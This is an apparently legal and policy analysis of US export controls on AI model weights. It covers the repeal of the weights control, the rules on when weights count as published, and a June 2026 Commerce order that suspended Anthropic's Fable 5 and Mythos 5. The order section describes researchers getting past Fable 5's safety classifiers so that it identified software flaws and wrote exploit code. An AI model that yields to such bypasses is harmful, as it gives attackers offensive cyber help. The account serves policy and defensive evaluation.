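The French company in the earlier example, which trained a closed model in France on such chips, therefore no longer needs BIS's permission under section 734.9(l) to send the weights to Brazil. The red flag for cloud providers applied only to models covered by ECCN 4E091, so it no longer serves a purpose.

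According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed "most of" the January 2025 rule but kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Neither provision controls model weights.

In the summary and opening list of changes, BIS writes that it never enforced the January 2025 rule and that the repeal formalizes the May 2025 announcement. It does not mention weights there, so it gives no separate reason for lifting the control on them and does not reserve the option of a future one. The accompanying press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the repeal.

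In an unusual statement, the press release describes the rule's text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The decision to end the weights control may therefore not reflect the judgment of BIS's own specialists.

BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could still revise it. The summaries by Holland & Knight and National Law Review list no new control on weights to replace the old one.

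### The law for closed weights today

A frontier model's closed weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, so they most likely belong in the residual class, EAR99. After the May 2025 announcement, the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote that there were now "no express controls on general purpose AI models". ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations then, but the statement has been a fair description of the control list since November 19, 2026.

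The developer still needs permission for some exports of EAR99 weights:

- **Embargoed destinations.** Sending the weights to Cuba, Iran or North Korea generally requires authorization from BIS or the Treasury Department.
- **Restricted parties.** For many of the foreign companies and organizations on BIS's Entity List, a license is necessary for anything subject to the EAR.
- **Weapons uses.** As with military-intelligence uses, the developer needs a license if it knows that the recipient will use the weights to develop or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for certain missile programs.

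BIS can add to these requirements by sending the developer an is-informed letter. Otherwise, the developer appears free to send its weights almost anywhere, including to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai that is on no restricted list. The company would need a license to import the most advanced American chips to run the model, but not to receive the model. Because the export of the model needs no license, BIS cannot make testing a condition of granting one.

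The law is less clear for a model trained to supply technology that is already controlled. Suppose an engineering company fine-tunes a model on its unpublished methods for making a controlled jet engine part. If a user can get those methods by asking the model, sending the weights abroad looks much like sending the methods themselves, which would need a license for many destinations. Gibson Dunn noted that it was an open question whether and how export controls apply to such models.

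BIS would find it hard to decide when weights count as controlled technology. A file of weights does not contain a readable copy of the methods, and the model may give them correctly in one answer and wrongly in the next. BIS would have to decide how complete and reliable the answers must be. That would require testing the model, but only for what it reveals about the controlled item, not for every way someone could misuse it.

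BIS issued three guidance documents with the May 2025 press release. In one, it warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. A supplier may therefore need a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to train a model for such a purpose on behalf of a company headquartered in any of these countries. BIS gave a similar warning to Americans who help with the training, even if they don't export anything.

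The guidance did not create new law but applied BIS's existing restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence uses. Those restrictions do not depend on how many operations a developer uses for training, so an American cloud company could need a license to train a small model for a Chinese missile program, before there were any finished weights to export. A&O Shearman points out that the documents are not official rules, although they show that BIS intends to examine transactions anywhere in the world, whether or not the parties are American.

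## When weights count as published and escape control

BIS could again require a license for a frontier model's closed weights, either by putting them back on the control list or by sending their developer an is-informed letter. Neither step would work on weights the developer had already published, because published technology and software generally fall outside the EAR. BIS would then have no license to attach a testing condition to.

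### The test for publication

In section 734.3(b)(3), the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes information and software that "are published, as described in § 734.7". The definition itself is in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, and a developer can break it into four questions:

1. Are the weights unclassified? They are unless the government has classified them as national security information.
2. Are they available to the public?
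3. Are they free of restrictions on "further dissemination", so that people who get them can pass them on?
4. Do they fall outside two exceptions, one for encryption software and one for files used to make firearms?

If all four answers are yes, the weights are published. BIS's non-exhaustive list of ways to make something public includes selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one, placing a document in an open library, handing it out at an open conference, and posting it on a website that the public can visit.

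For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether weights are software or technology, because the exclusion covers both.

Charging for weights probably doesn't stop them from counting as published either, although it once could. Before 2016, the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software* covered material distributed free or for no more than the cost of copying and delivering it. The guidance at the time, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, treated a handbook sold for much more than its production cost as still controlled. BIS has since dropped the price limit, and its current examples of published information include information that people "purchase".

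The developer first decides whether its weights are published. If it is unsure, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lets it ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Section 734.6 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) makes BIS the only agency responsible for deciding whether an item is subject to the EAR. But nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a ruling on that question, so a developer that posts its weights risks BIS later disagreeing.

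### Why posting a file needs no license

Just before a developer posts its weights, they are unpublished and subject to the EAR. Uploading them to a website that people abroad can visit looks like an export. If BIS required a license for such weights, would the developer need one to upload them?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faced this objection when it rewrote the definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). One commenter pointed out that a company could apparently remove controlled technology from the EAR just by publishing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the website could be obscure and the file might stay up only briefly. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS replied that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, and it did not add a requirement to get permission before publishing.

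This reply doesn't directly address the moment of upload, but other parts of the rules suggest that no license is needed. BIS treats a manuscript as published once its author submits it to a journal intending to make it public, even if the editors are abroad. Under the guidance in force before 2016, researchers did not need a license for a planned publication. It would be odd to let an author send a file privately to a foreign editor but require a license to give the same file to everyone.

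### Four ways for weights to get out

| How people get the weights | Are they published? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download them under a permissive license | Yes | BIS's definition and its January 2025 rule |
| Anyone can download them after accepting limits on use | Probably, if users can pass them on | Lawyers' inference |
| The developer gives them only to approved researchers | Usually not | BIS's definition, with some inference |
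| A thief posts them online | Unclear | BIS acknowledged the gap but did not fill it |

The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 under the MIT license, which lets people use, change and share the weights. The license requires them to keep a copyright notice with each copy, but BIS has said that copyright protections don't stop an item from counting as published. BIS relied on the exclusion for published items when it left open weights out of ECCN 4E091. The exclusion covers only what the developer has posted, so if a developer publishes one version of a model and keeps a fine-tuned version private, the private version is still subject to the EAR.

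Licenses that limit use are harder to classify. Suppose a developer lets anyone download its weights who clicks to agree not to use them for surveillance. The definition mentions restrictions on dissemination, not use, so these weights should count as published if users can share them. Similarly, under section 742.15(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security treats encryption source code as publicly available even if companies have to pay a royalty to sell products they build with it.

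BIS's definition of "published" doesn't settle whether weights qualify if the license also forbids users to share them. The ban most obviously reads as a restriction on further dissemination, which would mean the weights are not published. The developer could reply that copyright law forbids people to copy most books and journals, and BIS still counts those as published. BIS could answer that a promise not to share a file restricts more than copyright does, and that developers could otherwise call any confidentiality agreement a copyright license. When the January 2025 rule came out, lawyers writing on Mondaq said that many open-weight models would escape it, "depending on the terms of their license", but did not say which terms would disqualify a model.

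A developer that gives its weights only to approved researchers has not made them available to the public, and it will usually forbid the researchers to share them. The separate exclusion for fundamental research is unlikely to apply, because it requires that the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

There may be an exception if the developer plans to publish the weights later. BIS treats some material, which can include datasets and algorithms, as published when its author sends it to "researchers conducting fundamental research" and intends to make it public if it is accepted for publication or presentation. A developer could argue that this lets it send weights to a foreign university for testing before a public release. The argument is plausible, but the rule doesn't fit weights neatly, because BIS had papers and conferences in mind and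 a developer can post weights without anyone accepting them first.

Of the cases that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not resolved, it has come closest to discussing theft. In 2016, a commenter noted that the definition of "published" did not seem to cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws dealt with such cases.

If a thief posts a company's closed weights on a public website, they could count as published, because BIS's definition does not require the owner to be the one who makes them public. Another reading is that they are still restricted, because the owner never gave anyone permission to share them. The first reading fits the wording better and avoids making everyone who passes on a widely available file responsible for export compliance, but it would let a thief end the government's control over a model. Even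 on that reading, the thief could have violated the EAR by sending the weights abroad before posting them, if that export needed a license.

### Closed models sold to the public

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. The Harvard Law Review essay then suggested that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in section 734.7. The essay describes the section as an exception for software that has spread widely. Anthropic sold access to the public, so perhaps it had already published its models.

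But customers received only the models' answers, and making those public doesn't make the weights public. Similarly, a consultant who answers questions from anyone who calls has not published the confidential manual she consults.

Selling software widely doesn't necessarily make it published, even when customers receive a copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a license exception for mass-market software, which the eCFR describes as software "generally available to the public" through retail sales. The exception covers every destination except a few countries that the United States considers supporters of terrorism. If retail software were automatically published, it would not need an exception. By contrast, BIS guidance treats a mass-market app as outside the EAR once anyone can download it for free, provided its developer has first completed the steps for mass-market encryption.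 This suggests that price may still matter for software, despite the change in the definition, so selling downloads of model weights might not count as publishing them.

The January 2025 rule is also strong evidence against the argument that selling access to a model publishes it. BIS wrote ECCN 4E091 to control closed weights but did not restrict access through applications. If selling access counted as publication, the entry would not have covered the leading commercial models it was meant for, and their developers could have sent the full weights anywhere.

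The argument works better as a reply to the government. If the Commerce Department claims that letting a foreign engineer use a model releases the model's technology to her, the developer can answer that it has released the same technology to everyone who can buy a subscription. BIS's own examples of publication include release by subscription. The department would then have to explain why using the model conveys its technology to the engineer but not to the public. It could say that customers have no way to pass on the model, or that the developer's terms forbid them to copy its abilities. Still, the reply would be awkward for the government as long as the developer really did sell to anyone who wanted to buy.

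### Two kinds of file that stay under control

The exclusion for published items is partly a policy choice, and BIS has already narrowed it twice by regulation. But the Harvard Law Review essay connects the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information, and the court cases on encryption and firearm files test how far the government can restrict that access.

The first exception covers encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002, which remains subject to the EAR after publication unless it meets further conditions. Source code must be publicly available and meet the conditions of section 742.15(b). Object code must also be publicly available, and the matching source code must meet those conditions. BIS treats a printed book of encryption source code as outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk is subject to the EAR unless it meets the conditions.

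The main condition is that the developer notify the government. Developers used to have to email BIS and a government encryption coordinator the internet address of any such source code, or a copy of it. Section 742.15(b) now requires notice only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that are secret or that no recognized standards body has approved. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply or get the code approved, but a developer who skips a required notice cannot claim the exclusion.

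The second exception, in section 734.7(c), is much stricter. It keeps certain files for making firearms subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted it in 2020 to protect national security and foreign policy interests. According to a Federal Register notice (2021), an injunction kept these files under the State Department's rules until May 26, 2021, when an appeals court's order took effect.

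BIS drew the firearm exception narrowly, so it applies only to software or technology for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that falls under one of four named list entries. The file must be on the internet and ready for a machine, such as a 3D printer, to use in making the part or weapon. A magazine article explaining how a rifle works is still outside the EAR.

Weights resemble these files in that a person with suitable hardware and software can use them without understanding the numbers inside. But a firearm file has one obvious product, whereas a general-purpose model can write a wedding speech or help someone attack a computer network. BIS could identify the firearm files by their function, but to identify dangerous weights it would need a test or a proxy, such as the number of operations used in training.

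### What an exception for weights would have to state

BIS could add a paragraph (d) to section 734.7 to keep some published weights under control. It would have to settle several points:

- **The weights covered.** Both existing exceptions refer to entries on the control list, but weights no longer have one. Without a new entry, most exports of published weights would still need no license.
- **The act that needs permission.** For encryption, BIS has a separate definition of "export", in section 734.17, which includes making code available online to people abroad. A similar definition for weights would prevent a developer from arguing that it only put a file on an American server.
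- **The way out.** BIS could require a notice, a notice with evaluation results, or a license. For a testing scheme, it would also have to name the tests and state whether a bad result would block publication.
- **Copies and modified versions.** Thousands of people may already have the weights, and some will have fine-tuned or compressed them. BIS would have to decide whether each of them needs permission to share a copy.
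- **Foreign models.** Because the EAR cover items in the United States wherever they came from, an American website that hosts a Chinese company's weights could need permission to offer them to foreign users, even though the Chinese company could post them at home.

A broad exception would also make US rules differ from those of its allies. When BIS revised its definition in 2016, it noted that the wording was substantially the same as that of four international export control groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Unless other members adopted the same exception, a developer in France could publish weights that a developer in California could not.

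### The incentive to publish

Suppose BIS brought back a license requirement for closed weights and granted licenses only after an evaluation of the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The California developer wants to send its weights to a Malaysian company. It can pay for the evaluation, wait for the results and risk a refusal, or it can avoid the license requirement by posting the weights online, where anyone, including the Malaysian company, can download them. A rule meant to keep an untested model from one foreign company could therefore lead the developer to release it worldwide.

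Most developers of the best closed models would not publish their weights to avoid a few weeks of testing, because they earn money from being the only ones who have them. The incentive to publish is stronger for a developer whose model is only slightly better than the free alternatives, or is old enough that few people still pay for it. It is also stronger for a developer that expects its model to fail the evaluation, and those are the weights BIS would least want online.

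The exclusion could also lead developers, long before publication, to design their businesses around open weights and sell hosting or support instead, to avoid the evaluation. BIS could reduce this incentive by making the evaluation quick or by requiring a similar one before publication. A requirement before publication would cover more of the risk but would need the exception described above.

### Should open weights stay outside?

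The case for leaving published weights uncontrolled rests heavily on Chinese competition. A July 2026 article in National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads and formed the base of about 40 percent of new modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Singapore's flagship national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think were built on Qwen.

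These figures measure popularity, not capability, and OpenRouter's users are not typical of everyone who uses AI. But the figures do show that foreign companies have alternatives to American models. If BIS restricted American open weights, many of these companies could choose a Chinese model that BIS had not required anyone to test. The United States would lose influence over which models other countries build on and might gain little safety. Open weights also let independent researchers look for dangers, which was one of BIS's reasons for not restricting them in January 2025.

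The evidence on capability can support either side. In May 2026, CAISI, the government's AI testing body, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review. In July, CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release and found it comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American closed model released about six months earlier. France's Mistral, the strongest developer outside the two leading countries, had a strong open-weight model, but it was short of the frontier.

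The gap may be smaller in some areas. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on July 16, was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by July 27. A single coding leaderboard is weak evidence of overall capability, and neither it nor CAISI's overall comparisons measure how much a model would help someone planning a biological attack.

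Opponents of controls argue that with a gap of six to eight months, an American restriction would soon be pointless because a comparable Chinese model would be available. Supporters conclude from the same gap that any dangerous ability in today's closed models could be in a freely downloadable file next year, which nobody could recall. A delay of several months could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws that a model had found.

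The competition argument is stronger against a rule that blocks publication than against a requirement to test a model and report the results, because a developer could meet that requirement and still publish. Testing and reporting would cost a large company little compared with training the model, but could burden a university or a small company. The reports would give defenders warning about American models, but the requirement would not cover weights that a Chinese company posts from China.

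The government can test published weights without any export rule, because CAISI can download them and run its own evaluations without the developer's cooperation. With closed weights, it has to rely on access that the developer provides. Publication therefore makes testing easier, but the government can no longer act on the results before the model spreads.

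## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export licensing to halt AI models already in use, the only known case of its kind. It told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Customers had never received the weights, so the order's application to them rested on the disputed idea that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export.

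### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers to requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

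The government had already tested Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past the safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak," a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release. That unnamed person is the only source for the claim.

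Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

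Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign nationals, including those working in the United States. A developer that had verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving some of them, so a similar order might have a much smaller effect on a company with better records.

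### What the letter required

Reporters from Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies of the letter. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, says Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied worldwide "until further notice." Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations and explained how to apply for a license.

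This was an is-informed letter, and Lutnick cited two provisions in it, according to Mondaq:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA** lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

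BIS has often sent such letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented, and lawyers doubt that either provision supports a license requirement for all foreigners worldwide.

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he feared use of the models by foreign military intelligence. Both reports can be right if he named the kind of risk that section 744.22(b) covers but offered no evidence of it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

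Officials offered other explanations outside the letter. One said that day that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 12. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

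These explanations call for different remedies. Anthropic could repair a weak safeguard and let testers check the repair, and it could drop a partner that worried the government. It could do little about the state of the government's computers except wait. A developer that receives such a letter needs to know which problem to solve, and Anthropic had to find out in near-daily meetings with officials.

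### Was the weakness minor?

Anthropic argued from the start that the Amazon researchers had got nothing dangerous out of Fable 5. On June 12 it said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. By June 30 it had run comparisons in which three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

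Anthropic explains this result by saying that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A bypass may therefore unlock only this "safety margin" of harmless requests, and the company put the Amazon finding in that group. It treats a bypass as more serious if it unlocks one harmful ability, and most serious if it unlocks a whole class of them.

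More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome and ran the comparisons itself. Its first statement left out the exploit code, which the company didn't mention until June 30. The comparisons cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a determined attacker might obtain more by developing their method. The government had some reason to worry about that, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was the same as Mythos 5.

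Anthropic has a stronger case against the standard that the order implied. It believes that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it said so when it released Fable 5. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, the government would have to stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. Officials needed a way to decide which bypasses were serious enough to justify a recall, but the industry had no agreed scale for rating them.

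Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scoring system for bypasses. It would score each bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things.

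### How the department lifted the order

Lutnick first relaxed the order on June 26, in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He had decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 organizations, all U.S. institutions, including companies and government agencies.

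Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Restrictions on Fable 5 remained, so Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first. This suggests that the department was relying largely on its choice of users.

He withdrew the remaining controls in a third letter on June 30, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1.

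| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for any foreign person or destination | The same |
| June 26 | No change | No license needed for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own |
| June 30 | License requirement withdrawn | License requirement withdrawn |

Legally, neither model still needed an export license. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that a license was "no longer required" for exports of "the Mythos or Fable models." Some later accounts nevertheless imply that Mythos 5 remained under control. S&P Global (2026), for example, describes the outcome as a partial reversal.

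The confusion probably comes from how few people could use Mythos 5. By June 30 Anthropic had restored it only to the U.S. organizations approved on June 26, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other U.S. and foreign Glasswing partners. In an update the next day, it wrote that access to both models "is now restored." Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, so restoring access did not make it generally available. The government kept some influence over who received it, but no longer through a license requirement.

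### New safeguards, testing and promises

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic worked closely with officials to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government's CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The classifier also stops a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

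In his post, Lutnick instead based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. He added that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5." He mentioned neither the classifier nor CAISI in the posts that Fox Business quotes.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), his letter of June 30 contained promises by Anthropic to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity.

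The department lifted the order after new safeguards, government testing and a set of promises. Neither side has said that passing a CAISI test was the condition, or what score would have been enough. If CAISI really thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too, its tests alone can't explain why the department imposed the order and then withdrew it. The clearest changes in between were the new classifier and the promises, though the government had also had more than two weeks to prepare its own systems.

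Anthropic gave more detail than Lutnick did about what it had agreed to do. Before the broad release of any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners access to the model and its safeguards for testing. It will also assign staff to work with the testers and provide computing power for government testing and research.

This is close to a testing requirement, but Lutnick removed the need for a license instead of granting one with conditions he could enforce through the EAR's penalties. If Anthropic broke its promises, the department's evident remedy would be to bring back the license requirement, a right Lutnick reserved in the letter in case the company should "fail to adhere to its commitments." The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the passage in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and points out that Lutnick set no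 criteria for bringing the requirement back and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm had represented a company that sued over the order, but its description fits the terms that became public.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit without a ruling

On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked to see the evaluations behind the order and to know who had taken part in them. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and what criteria Anthropic would have to meet to get the order lifted. They requested answers by June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order.

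At a House hearing in July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters as for license applications. The House members had asked specifically about the interagency and public notice process that ECRA sets for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler's general explanation about letters did not settle whether that process applied to this order.

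Members also asked Kessler about the evidence. He would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House, but he insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. If CAISI did assess Fable 5 before June 12, its findings would be the best evidence on whether the order was justified. Anthropic's account of CAISI's later opinion is another reason to want to see them.

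Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23, it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Legion also raised the protection of informational materials.

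Sawicki (2026) reported that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims in early July, days after news that the department had withdrawn the order. No judge had ruled on them. The timing shows how hard it is to get a court ruling on an order of this kind. The department imposed the order in an evening and withdrew it a week after the suit began, which left Legion with little to ask a judge to stop.

### The executive order of June 2 and the release of GPT-5.6

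Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump had promised a voluntary approach. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The process would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model." Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such models and help it choose trusted partners for early use.

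The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer planned to release the model to "other trusted partners." A developer that starts with a limited release would therefore have to give the government access earlier than the 30 days before public release that news reports often describe.

Lutnick's letter may not legally contradict section 3(c) of Trump's order, though it appears to. Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority, and Lutnick relied on ECRA. In section 5, Trump also left intact agencies' powers under other laws. The order therefore gives developers less assurance than it seems to.

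OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next big release. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, the company offered its three new models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, was limiting the release at the government's request, and had told the government who was taking part. The partners were around 20 government-approved organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default," because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

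CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source said the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8. A White House official disputed that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5.

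### Does voluntary testing now depend on the threat?

Spencer Fane argues that the June order made the voluntary framework coercive in practice, because developers now know they may face a similar order if they decline to cooperate. The best evidence for this is testimony from Kessler, who heads BIS, the agency that licenses exports. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ..." if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

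However, developers were letting the government test their models well before June 12. Anthropic says it had worked with U.S. agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years. OpenAI had been cooperating on GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic order, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The threat therefore can't explain why these companies began testing with the government.

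The threat of a similar order may explain why they accepted more than testing. OpenAI held back a finished product for almost two weeks under a process it openly disliked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the limited release, and at least one of them very likely had Anthropic in mind. But the executive order already provided for trusted partners to get models first, and OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. It called GPT-5.6 Sol its most capable model for cybersecurity and admitted that its tests could not capture every way someone might use it. Nobody outside the two organizations can tell how much the threat contributed to the delay.

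The Anthropic case also fits Kessler's description poorly, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch and received the letter three days after it. A license requirement gives a company that skipped government testing a clear reason to accept it next time. But if developers conclude that testing doesn't protect them, the threat gives them less reason to cooperate, and perhaps a reason to keep bad results to themselves. For the threat to encourage testing, BIS would have to say in advance what a developer gains by testing.

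The episode shows that the department can get a closed model taken offline within hours if the developer complies and runs the model on servers it controls. It doesn't show whether a developer could defeat such an order in court, or whether the department would treat another company the same way. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some observers therefore suspected the government had singled Anthropic out.

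There is no public evidence that the 18 days of controls prevented an attack. They delayed access for security teams using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. According to Anthropic's tests, anyone who wanted to repeat the Amazon result could have used another model in the meantime.

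## When foreign hosting or remote access is an export

A developer can serve a customer in Kuala Lumpur by copying the weights to a data center in Malaysia and answering prompts from there, or by keeping the weights in Virginia and sending only the answers abroad. The difference matters under the EAR because BIS can attach a testing condition only to a license, and it can require a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, including releases that count as exports.

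| How the model reaches someone | Is it an export? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the weights to its own server abroad | Yes | The file leaves the United States |
| The developer places the weights with a foreign cloud company | Yes | The file leaves, and another company holds it |
| The developer sends or stores the weights abroad with end-to-end encryption | No, while they stay encrypted and meet BIS's other conditions | Section 734.18 excludes such transfers |
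| A foreign employee in the United States opens and works with the weights | Probably, if weights are technology | It is a deemed export |
| A user abroad sends prompts to a model on a U.S. server | Probably not, though the Commerce Department appears to have treated it as one in June 2026 | The user gets answers and no copy of the model |
| A foreign national in the United States does the same | Probably not, with the same caveat | Nothing leaves the country, and the answers reveal no weights or source code |

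A "yes" in the table means BIS could require a license, not that it does. Since November 2026, closed weights have had no entry on the control list, so most exports of them need no license.

### Weights on a foreign server

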